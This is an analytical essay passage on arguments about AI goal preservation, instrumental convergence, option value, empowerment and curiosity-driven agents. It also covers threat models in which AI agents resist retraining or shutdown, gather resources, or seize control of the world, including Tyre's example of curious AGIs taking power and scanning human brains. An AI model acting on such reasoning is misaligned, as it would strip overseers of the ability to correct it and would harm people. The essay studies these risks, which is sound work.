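Deutsch is less worried about AGIs outclassing people, because a human brain can in principle carry out any computation that an AGI can, and technology can make up for differences in speed and memory. Eli Tyre, in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, accepts the principle but points out how inefficient it can be. People can learn to multiply, for example, but their brains use vastly more computation to do it than a simple program does. (The "crit rats" are critical rationalists, as people who share Popper's and Deutsch's view of knowledge call themselves.)

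### Judging goals by other goals

Tyre agrees with the critical rationalists that goals are ideas, and that an AGI's goals would probably change over time, perhaps more easily than a person's, because an AGI could edit its own code. Tyre also thinks it would be abhorrent to lock anyone's present values into an AGI. They disagree about what happens when an agent criticizes a goal. Tyre argues that the agent has to assess the goal by some standard, and that its other goals help set that standard.

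Tyre's example is a pre-medical student who begins to doubt that he should become a doctor. He might ask whether he would be happier as a programmer, or whether he could save more lives by working in finance and donating to fight malaria. He might realize that he chose medicine because he believed his parents would only really love him if he became a doctor like his father, and decide that he doesn't want to live that way. Each criticism appeals to something he already cares about. If somebody urged him to spend his life painting things orange so that the world would contain more orange things, he would accept the logic but ignore the advice.

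The student can criticize these deeper goals too. He can ask why he wants money and answer that it would bring him security. Eventually he either reaches something he values for no further reason or finds that his reasons are circular. Tyre concludes that some sets of goals are self-stabilizing, meaning that an agent with them can criticize them freely and will still decide to keep them.

Tyre suggests a real-life case: people with a low sex drive would refuse a pill to raise it, and people with a high one would refuse a pill to remove it. The evidence is informal. It comes from workshops where participants answered a rather different question on a worksheet, whether they would make everyone in the world asexual or make everyone bisexual. But the pattern is believable, and people could fit it without being closed-minded.

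Tyre's extreme case is a creative, fully general intelligence that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. It often thinks of other goals, and adopts the ones it expects to lead to more paperclips. It can understand any argument for doing something else, but no argument gives it a reason to stop making paperclips.

### Does the student escape?

The student has several standards and can use some to criticize others, so he could give up any of his goals, and over a lifetime he might replace them all. Suppose he starts out wanting to save lives, earn money and please his parents. He takes a laboratory job to save lives, discovers a love of research, and stops caring about money because pursuing it keeps him out of the laboratory. Later he moves abroad to join a better research group and finds that he no longer needs his parents' approval. Finally he drops medical research for a question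 in pure biology that will probably never save anyone. He made each change for a reason he accepted at the time, but he has none of his original goals left.

Tyre is unsure whether any consistent agent would abandon all its original goals. The example suggests that one could, if experience can give it new things to care about. Tyre's principle therefore limits each change of goals but doesn't determine which goals the agent ends up with.

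The paperclip maximizer has no second standard, so it can't begin this process. A critical rationalist can answer that Tyre gets this result by treating the maximizer's standard as beyond criticism. On Deutsch's account, the criteria a mind uses are conjectures too, so it can adopt a new aim without justifying it by the old ones, as long as the new aim survives criticism. Experience may also count in the new aim's favour in a way nobody could have predicted. In the exchange Tyre was answering, one critical rationalist pointed to people who learn to find skydiving exhilarating instead of terrifying.

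Criticism can also show that a goal is muddled. A paperclip maximizer will have to decide whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip, and it can't settle that by counting paperclips. If it appeals to what paperclips are for, it is using a second standard.

This answer shows how a mind could give up a narrow goal, but not that every general intelligence would. A designer could define "paperclip" precisely, and the agent could treat experience only as information about how to make more paperclips. Critical rationalists might deny that such an agent is really creative, but they would then have to show that it would also be bad at science and planning.

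Tyre doesn't think the possibility of such a mind makes it probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers who defend the modest claim that an AI could have almost any motive and then rely on the stronger claim that hostile motives are likely. Tyre allows that a paperclip maximizer might arise only through malice or an extremely improbable accident.

Tyre's more serious worry is about agents with many goals. People who argue about how to live can appeal to each other's compassion, sense of fairness and curiosity, which are products of human evolution. An AGI might start without most of these feelings. The same arguments would then fail to persuade it, and criticizing its goals would lead it to different ones than people reach. It could be as open-ended as the student and still end up indifferent to people.

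From there, Tyre appeals to instrumental convergence to conclude that human extinction is the default outcome. That conclusion is too quick, because Tyre admits to having almost no idea what urges an AI's training would give it, and should therefore also be uncertain about the outcome.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Omohundro argues that an agent has reason to preserve its end goal because it is more likely to achieve that goal if future versions of itself pursue it too (summarized in Everitt, Lea and Hutter, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018).

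The argument applies even to an agent willing to reflect on its goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and since it has not changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. Keeping the goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so the agent keeps it.

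Häggström also describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

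In an example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because there is no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues agree that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and can be perfectly rational, and they claim only that dropping it isn't irrational.

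The obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. A critic of the paper makes this point with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal and never finish unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this and doesn't press it, even though she still has the goal and pressing the button is necessary to achieve it.

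Southan and colleagues answer that goals are a special kind of means. They argue that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has it, because the failure comes only afterwards. The critic responds that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, whether or not one later counts as having failed. For example, someone who sets off across a desert without water is irrational from the start, even before she is thirsty.

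The critic is right about Marian if she wants a blue wall, because her not minding later won't get the wall painted. But Southan and colleagues may be right about Ronya. Most people who like cake want to eat it only as long as they like it, so they would lose nothing they now care about if their tastes changed. Whether an agent has reason to preserve a goal therefore depends on whether it wants the result regardless of what it later wants.

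The difference shows up in how an agent scores its options. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips today and can change its goal overnight. Tomorrow it will make 10 more if it keeps its goal, or bake 10 cakes if it switches to cakes. It could also adopt the goal of there being sand in the desert, which would score 1,000 tomorrow with no effort.

| How the agent judges the two days | Keep paperclips | Switch to cakes | Switch to sand | Result |
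|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days by today's goal | 20 | 10 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| Each day by the goal it has on that day | 20 | 20 | 1,010 | Switches to sand |
| By its failures at goals it still has at the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

An agent that judges both days by today's goal is an ordinary goal maximizer. It preserves its goal because of how it chooses, whether or not philosophers would call the alternative irrational. An agent that judges each day by that day's goal has a strong incentive to give itself the easiest goal it can find. Only the agent that counts failures behaves as the timing argument allows, and it has no reason to keep or change its goal.

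Southan accepts that AI systems may well protect their goals for other reasons, such as developers building them to judge the future by their present values, and doesn't present the argument as a prediction. The timing problem therefore doesn't weaken the maximizer's incentive to protect its goals. But it shows that goal preservation doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone, so an open-ended problem solver that holds its goals provisionally may have no reason to protect them.

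Having several goals weakens the case further. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help with one of an agent's final goals without helping with them taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. The student's wish to please his parents may get in the way of everything else he wants, in which case most of his goals give him a reason to get rid of it.

### When keeping one's desires is likelier

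Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires will usually keep those desires in simple decisions. This finding depends on how well each choice serves the agent's present desires, not on what rationality requires, so the timing problem doesn't affect it.

The bias can be larger than in Gallow's two-prize example. Suppose the agent can choose among n prizes if it keeps its desires, but would certainly take one particular prize if it changed them. Then n of the n + 1 possible outcomes require keeping its desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its desires with probability n/(n + 1), which is 9/10 for nine prizes.

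Gallow shows that the bias also exists when the agent cares only about which of two prizes it gets. Such an agent never strictly prefers to change its desires. Half the time, its new desires would choose the prize it already prefers, so it doesn't mind whether it changes. The rest of the time, they would choose the other prize, so it wants to keep the desires it has.

This is because the change takes away a choice without offering anything in return. But revising one's goals often does offer something. A scientist who lets a new field change her interests may expect to discover projects she couldn't have thought of before, and may trust her later self to choose among them in a way she would now approve of. If those projects outnumber the ones she would otherwise have, the same counting argument gives her a reason to accept the change. Gallow's bias therefore gives an agent reason to resist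 arbitrary changes to its desires, but much less reason to resist changes it expects to be improvements.

### Protecting the freedom to change

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal all along would have been to maximize paperclips only until a worthier goal came along, by some more fundamental measure of worth. On this view, an agent that seems to revise its final goals has a deeper goal, which it doesn't revise and would protect.

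Deutsch would deny that an agent needs a permanent standard for judging its aims, since a mind can criticize its standards too. But even if he is right, an agent that wants to find better aims has reason to stop anyone from freezing its current aims, damaging its ability to reason, or switching it off. This fits his expectation that some enslaved AGIs would rebel.

Such an agent would also care about how its goals change. Most people are willing to hear arguments about how to live, but as Tyre notes, they would be horrified by a pill that removed their empathy. But a skilled manipulator might also use false claims to talk an agent into aims it would otherwise reject. An open-ended agent therefore has to tell honest criticism from manipulation using only its present standards.

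Because of this, someone who thinks an open-ended agent's goals are mistaken can try to convince it, which would be hopeless with a paperclip maximizer. But if its developers decide to retrain it without its agreement, it may resist them as hard as a maximizer would.

### Does better reasoning bring better morals?

Many critical rationalists expect the goals of creative minds to improve over time, in morality as well as in science. If so, a highly intelligent agent might come to see that it shouldn't seize power, whatever its original goals were.

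Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a similar possibility without relying on Deutsch's theory of knowledge. The usual argument for existential risk from AI has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the full range of human abilities and more, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

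General intelligence includes being able to step back from a task. An adult who plays chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a system to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that winning by better play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a system that can reason about its power supply should also be able to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

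They add that decision theory doesn't forbid an agent from revising its utilities. Theorists usually hold the utility function fixed and update beliefs, but the philosopher Olav Vassend has observed that the formal theory would also allow holding beliefs fixed and updating the utility function.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, though how often it would do so may depend on its design. It could consider the idea that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but intelligence also helps an agent reject false ideas. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the idea is false when keeping a promise leads to no more wins than breaking it. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the AI can see that killing everyone would be worse and still not care.

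Häggström argues that moral insight would change the AI's behaviour only if three contested philosophical claims were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but admits that if it held, most of the reasoning behind goal preservation would fail. The answer to Lindenfors would then beg the question, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips.

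Even that might not protect people. If the true morality were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent AI might turn human bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse that view.

Müller and Cannon do show that the orthogonality thesis needs a defence when applied to agents that reflect. They suggest its supporters could assume that an AI may have moral insight without any motivation to act on it, which is close to what Häggström does. This assumption is debatable, but it requires much less than the Tall Order. Deutsch's own account of history also counts against automatic moral progress. Prehistoric people had fully human mental potential, yet Deutsch describes the content of their thoughts as monstrously inhuman. Their ability to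 reason did not improve their morals while their culture suppressed criticism, so an AGI's morals would presumably also depend on its upbringing and company.

Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but it always ends at the one correct morality if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and developers would then need to start an AI on a path towards a good one. Häggström also mentions that the path might never settle, which is the case closest to Deutsch's picture of endless improvement. This would make safety harder to judge, because people could examine such an agent's goals today, find them harmless and still know little about its goals in ten years.

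### Creativity with a fixed objective

Separately from his thesis about goals, Deutsch predicted in the essay that programmers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it in order to build an AGI. In Tyre's summary of the critical-rationalist view, which the view's supporters accepted as accurate, programs that follow a preset method to solve a preset problem might do some harm but could never be strategic, creative adversaries. The summary includes all of modern machine learning among these programs.

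If the forecast means that such training can't produce new knowledge, it has turned out to be wrong. In 2026, AI systems trained largely in this way settled several famous open problems in mathematics. The proofs required ideas that nobody had given the systems.

A critical rationalist could point out that people had already posed the problems, and that a proof, like a checkmate, either works or doesn't. This fairly defends the narrower forecast that training to a testable objective won't produce a mind that chooses its own aims. The mathematical results neither test that forecast nor refute Deutsch's view of what such a mind would be like.

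But they do remove much of the reassurance the view seemed to offer. If creating new knowledge required the freedom to revise every objective, nobody could build a system that was both highly inventive and devoted to a single goal. The systems of 2026, however, were inventive about means while pursuing goals that people had set.

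## Does not knowing the next problem make resources more attractive?

An agent that can revise all its aims can't be sure what it will be working on in ten years. It might need a laboratory, a fast computer or a lot of money, and these may be hard to get by the time it finds out, so it has a reason to gather things that are useful for many purposes. A goal maximizer that knows exactly what it wants may need only a few specific things. By this argument, an open-ended problem solver could be more acquisitive than a goal maximizer.

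### Preference for flexibility

Option value is the value of keeping choices open before an agent knows which one it will want. The economist Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that choose a menu now and one item from it later.

Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant a week ahead, and she is equally likely to want fish or steak that night. The dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, while a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew which dish she would want, a restaurant that served only that dish would also be worth 10.

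Kreps proved a result in the opposite direction. If an agent's preferences over menus meet certain conditions, one of which is that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, the agent chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. In a simple version, the value of a menu M is:

value(M) = Σ P(taste) × (value of the best item in M, given that taste)

POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, has the same structure, because it averages how well an agent could do over many possible reward functions. But that average represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goals. As Tarsney describes the convergence thesis, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental ones. A goal maximizer knows its own goals, so it does not need to average. An open-ended agent, however, does not know which problems it will work on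 later, so it has the same reason to average as the observer.

One of Thorstad's best objections to the theorems is that agents act on the goals they have, not on permutations of them. This objection is weaker for an agent that doesn't know its next goal, because that agent does act on an average of possible goals. But the objection still applies to the weights in that average, which come from the agent's own expectations. A biologist who expects to stay in biology gives almost no weight to problems that only an army could solve.

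The argument also requires the agent to care now about problems it will only have later. Many people do this when they save for retirement without knowing what they will spend the money on. But an agent might care about a problem only once it starts working on it. Such an agent would have no reason to collect tools in advance. An open-ended problem solver could be either kind of agent.

An agent can't list future problems that nobody has thought of yet. Kreps had already reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies when Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended it in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. They also let the agent prefer a smaller menu in some contingencies. A dieter, for example, may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve cake because she expects to give in if cake is available. An agent that distrusts its later self could likewise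 have reason to avoid acquiring some kinds of power.

### Ten possible problems

Suppose an agent's next problem is equally likely to be any of ten, and solving it is worth 1. Each problem has a special tool that solves only that problem. A general resource, such as a large block of computing time, solves six of the ten. The agent can take only one of these, and has to choose before the problem arrives.

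An agent that knows its next problem takes the special tool that matches it and is certain to succeed. If it doesn't know the problem, its chance of success is 0.1 with a special tool and 0.6 with the general resource, so it takes the general resource.

Now suppose the tools are free but the resource has a cost. The agent that knows its problem won't pay anything for it, while the other agent will pay up to 0.5. Agents with some idea of what is coming fall in between. Suppose the likeliest problem is one of the six and has probability q, and the other nine are equally likely. The tool for that problem succeeds with probability q, and the resource succeeds with probability q + 5(1 − q)/9, so the agent will pay up to 5(1 − q)/9 for the resource:

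| Probability of the likeliest problem | Chance of success with its tool | Chance of success with the resource | Most the agent would pay for the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The incentive looks even stronger when the agent has to take a risk to get the resource. If the attempt has a probability p of leaving the agent with nothing, the least certain agent tries whenever (1 − p) × 0.6 exceeds 0.1. It would accept a risk of up to 83 percent, while the agent that knows its problem would accept none.

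Much of this depends on the agent having to choose before it knows the problem. If it can wait until then and fetch the right tool, losing 0.1 to the delay, waiting is worth 0.9 and the resource is worth at most 0.6. Scientists don't buy every instrument they might need, because they can usually borrow or order one. An agent in their position has reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, which is much less alarming than hoarding. But if it expected people to refuse its requests, it would want its own stock.

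Goal maximizers often don't know their next problem either. A paperclip maximizer has a fixed goal, but it doesn't know whether the next obstacle will be a steel shortage, a rival or a lawsuit. If the ten problems are possible obstacles to making paperclips, it does the same calculation and takes the general resource. Any agent with a long-term project is uncertain about means, and open-endedness adds uncertainty about ends. This can make a large difference if the agent's possible aims require very different things. It makes hardly any difference if they all mainly require computing time, since the agent would want computing time whichever aim it ended up with.

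### Keeping options open for other people

Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, discussed "designing without final goals" in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He compared social planning to painting in oils, where each new patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what to paint. He thought that because people can foresee so little, their so-called final goals are really criteria for choosing the starting conditions they leave to their successors. He suggested leaving those successors as many alternatives as possible and avoiding commitments that they couldn't undo.

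Simon advises planners to keep options open, but this gives them no reason to seize power, because the options are for whoever decides next. A planner who took permanent control would be making the kind of commitment Simon warns against.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a similar aim for AI. Their agent considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, instead of trying to find out what people currently want. It estimates each person's chance of reaching each goal and favours actions that improve those chances. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 before adding them up, so that reliable options count for more. With a power of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes reachable with probability 1/2 each,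 scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

Heitzig and Potham expect this agent to follow orders, avoid irreversible changes and allocate resources fairly. They also expect it to protect itself from harm. Making an agent value other people's options therefore changes what it would use power for, but does not remove its reason to survive.

### Influence without a goal

Researchers have also tried to measure options without mentioning goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the greatest amount of information that its actions could send to its own sensors some number of steps later:

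empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the readings carry about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive. In the two-door example, empowerment is zero in the left hallway and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the right hallway, where the agent can still choose among three rooms.

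Klyubin and colleagues suggest that this quantity explains why sugar is useful to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, since each gives its owner more options. They also mention the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players recognised the importance of mobility, the number of moves available to a player. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, emphasises that the quantity measures potential influence, so the agent calculates what it could do to the world without having to do it.

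An agent can have influence over many things without being able to solve many problems. Suppose one control panel has ten buttons, each of which solves a different one of the agent's ten possible problems, and another has 100 switches that only turn coloured lights on and off. The buttons give the agent log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of empowerment and the switches give it 100, so an agent that maximized empowerment would choose the switches.

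*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that can attain many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but an agent with enormous empowerment may be unable to attain any of its possible goals. In simulated random environments, empowerment and the ability to attain goals were correlated, but the same state ranked highest on both only about half the time.

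An agent that doesn't know its next problem therefore has good reason to want the ten buttons and no reason to want the lights. Wanting flexibility is not the same as wanting control for its own sake. But an agent with no idea which problems to expect can't tell the buttons from the lights, so it might pursue control in general as a rough substitute for flexibility.

Some of the control an open-ended problem solver gains may come from learning what it can already do, which gives it more options without taking anything from anyone else. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. An agent in the study explored to improve its beliefs, and its believed control rose even though empowerment was not one of its objectives.

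### Curious game players

Experiments with video games show how an interest in novelty can lead to self-preservation. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents learned to play without seeing the score. They received a reward whenever they failed to predict the result of their actions, so a place stopped being rewarding once they knew it well. The study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games.

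The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because an agent can do well at some games just by learning to stay alive. Death became just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents learned to avoid it anyway, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the remaining bricks form more and more complicated patterns. Running out of lives restores the original wall, which an experienced agent can easily predict.

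Curiosity does not always make an agent cautious, though. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) imagine a player who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach what might be a secret room. Failure would probably end the game, but the only real penalty would be replaying a beginning that no longer interests her. The researchers tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using agents that received only a curiosity reward. Agents that counted the discoveries they could make after a "game over" explored more rooms than agents that counted only the discoveries before it. Dying can also be interesting in itself, since the curiosity reward rose sharply at several moments when an agent lost a life.

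Unlike Alice, an AI system that people switch off for good gets no replay. If it cares about future discoveries, shutdown means losing all of them, so it has a stronger reason to survive than the game players do.

But these agents always maximized the same measure, the size of their prediction errors, even as their interests changed with learning, so they were not open-ended problem solvers. The experiments show that an agent with constantly changing interests can still have a steady incentive to survive, but not whether it would keep that incentive if it could also criticize its interest in novelty.

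### Open-endedness in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually mean something else by "open-ended". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given time, something harder to predict always comes later. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier output always helps the observer predict what comes next.

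A television showing static is learnable but not novel, because once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, they have nothing more to learn. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it is novel, but the observer can't learn anything about the next channel from the old ones.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. But AlphaGo's objective never changed. A paperclip maximizer that kept inventing surprising but understandable machines would also qualify. Open-endedness in this sense describes what a system produces, so it doesn't imply that the system can revise its aims.

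Open-ended problem solving may nevertheless require a growing supply of resources. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because both the range of tasks and its neural network were too limited. Keeping it open-ended for longer would take a richer environment and a more capable agent. AdA did not try to get these, but an agent that wanted to keep making discoveries indefinitely would have a reason to seek more computing power and wider access to the world, even if it knew its next problem.

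Safety research on such systems has mostly addressed other dangers. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2025) lists seven kinds of risk, including unpredictability, misalignment and loss of control, but not the pursuit of power as a means to other goals. Its section on resources is about how much computing these systems need. For example, FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins.

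Sheth and colleagues also argue that a fixed reward makes a system easier to predict, because observers can expect the system to favour outcomes that score well. An open-ended system has no fixed reward to guide such predictions, and passing a safety test today may be weak evidence about what it will produce later. Option value helps an overseer slightly, because an agent's interest in money, computing power and information could be fairly easy to predict, and therefore to monitor, even if nobody can predict which problem it will choose next.

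### Would curious machines keep human society going?

*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Eli Tyre's reply to the critical rationalists, discusses a community of AGIs that want only to understand the universe. One critical rationalist had argued that these AGIs would keep human civilization going because they would want to study a working human society. In this argument, the AGIs would need to understand politics to cooperate with each other, and much of what people know about politics exists only in how they live together.

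Tyre doubts that minds which run a thousand times faster than ours, copy themselves and read each other's source code would learn much about cooperation from people. Even if they did want to study us, Tyre thinks they would not leave us in charge. In their position, Tyre would read all the books, record how existing economies and governments work, and then permanently seize control of the world in order to put groups of people in carefully designed situations and see how they cooperate. If the technology existed, Tyre would scan everyone's brain, destroying it in the process, and run the copies whenever an experiment needed subjects. Without that technology, the need for research subjects would hardly justify feeding eight billion people.

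Tyre argues that even if curious AGIs had a reason to keep humans around, they would leave them free only if that were the best available way to satisfy their curiosity. Tyre adds that people tend to stop looking for other ways once they find a reassuring answer. In Tyre's example, from a 2009 conference, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its progress in compressing what it observes, which he expected to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied that the AI would instead build devices that encrypted simple patterns and then gave it the keys, so that it could make endless easy progress. In the curiosity experiments, an agent in a maze could similarly reward itself by operating a television, without exploring any further.

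The critical rationalist could reply that captives are a poor guide to how free societies work. Option value also gives the AGIs a reason for restraint. If they don't know what they will want to study next, destroying the only known civilization would be a serious mistake, because they could never observe how it would have developed. This is a good argument against wiping people out but a weaker one for leaving them free, since the AGIs could keep one region as a nature reserve and take the rest, or rely on the stored copies. They would also have reason to prevent people from switching them off.

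Tyre's conclusion is convincing for the agents in the example, but curiosity is their "exclusive fundamental goal", which makes them close to maximizers. A scientist who is curious and also cares about her subjects would reject the brain scans however much she could learn from them. The exchange therefore shows that curiosity alone would not protect people, but it does not show what agents who also have other concerns would do.

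### Reasons to gather less

An agent that chooses its own problems can choose ones that suit the means it already has. In the ten-problem example, suppose all the problems are equally worthwhile and the agent can work on any of them. Any one special tool is then enough, because the agent can choose the problem that tool solves.

Usually some problems are more worthwhile than others. Suppose the value of solving each one is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent learns only after choosing its means. A special tool gives it an expected value of 1/2. The general resource lets it pick the best of six problems, which is worth 6/7 on average, or about 0.86. To get the resource, the agent would therefore accept up to a 42 percent risk of ending up with nothing. This is about half the 83 percent it would accept if it had to take whatever problem arrived, so being free to choose problems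 weakens the incentive to get the resource but does not remove it.

Hughes and colleagues recommend continually adjusting the difficulty of tasks to an agent's ability, so that they stay challenging but learnable. An agent that chose its own problems this way would ignore any that were far beyond its means. But if each problem is slightly harder than the last, the agent will keep needing slightly more than it has. That may be only a new idea if it works on mathematics, or a larger accelerator if it works on particle physics.

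Gathering resources also takes effort and has diminishing returns. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if sensing uses resources and an animal lives in complete darkness, selection for empowerment will favour losing its eyes. In the ten-problem example, suppose the agent can collect several general resources, and each one lets it solve 60 percent of the problems the others leave unsolved. The first adds 0.6 to its chance of success, the second 0.24 and the third 0.096. If the effort of collecting each one is equivalent to losing 0.1 from that chance, the agent stops after two.

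An open-ended agent, however, expects many problems and can often reuse what it has gathered. If it faces 20 problems in a row and values them equally, the third resource is worth 20 × 0.096 = 1.92, much more than the agent gives up to get it. The agent now stops after six resources. Twenty times as many problems justify only three times as many resources, which is somewhat reassuring. But the agent stops only because it has to give something up for each resource. If it gives up almost nothing, it has little reason to stop. Harm to other people deters it only if it cares about them or expects them to retaliate.

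People and other evolved agents have many interacting values. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty and sustainability, without any exact way to score these or weigh them against each other. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes the more radical argument that the number of possible combinations makes a realistic utility function physically impossible to compute, and that this rules out the convergence of instrumental values.

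The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. An agent doesn't have to calculate a complete utility function to see that money or computing power would probably be useful. General-purpose means are in fact most attractive when exact calculation is impossible. Othello players count their available moves because they can't work out the whole game. Heylighen's own account of living things also describes them as striving to survive and acquire resources, so evolved agents are evidence for some convergence rather than against it. (Heylighen thinks that language models lack these drives, because evolution did not shape them to maintain themselves.)

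Having many goals can still limit how far an agent will go to get resources. Some ways of getting them would damage other things the agent cares about, as in Thorstad's bank example. Even the harmless ways take time that the agent could spend on its other goals.

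## Does the danger lie in the plans that solve hard problems?

A goal maximizer, a planner and a curious scientist have different reasons to gather resources or leave them alone. Some researchers think these differences hardly matter once a problem is hard enough, because almost any plan that would solve it is dangerous, whoever carries it out. If they are right, a system that only proposes solutions and wants nothing for itself is no safer than a maximizer.

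### A random plan that works

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger, makes this argument with a thought experiment. The hard problem is to invent fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with short plans more likely to come up than long ones. All we know about it is that it would succeed. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

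- The problem is so hard that solving it usually takes a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to control as many resources as possible and eliminate potential threats.
- Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.

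None of these reasons is about what an agent wants. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself". Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the convergence thesis don't show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Bensinger's argument seems to avoid this objection, because a plan could be dangerous even if nobody involved wanted power.

Weighting plans by length has a large effect. Suppose each extra binary digit in a plan's description halves its chance of coming up. If it takes 20 digits to specify that nobody gets hurt, a plan with that instruction is about a million times less likely than the same plan without it, since 2²⁰ is about 1,000,000.

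But including a takeover also makes a plan's description longer. Suppose a modest plan has a 1 percent chance of success, and a version that begins with a takeover has a 50 percent chance. Looking only at plans that succeed makes the takeover version 50 times more likely relative to the modest one. Six extra binary digits in its description would more than cancel this, since each digit halves a plan's probability and 2⁶ = 64. So even if resources are useful, most successful plans will be dangerous only if the dangerous ones are also short.

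Some plans that solve hard problems are probably dangerous. For example, "build a powerful optimizer and tell it to invent emulation" is a very short plan that leaves everything else, including any takeover, to the optimizer.

### An adviser that only writes plans

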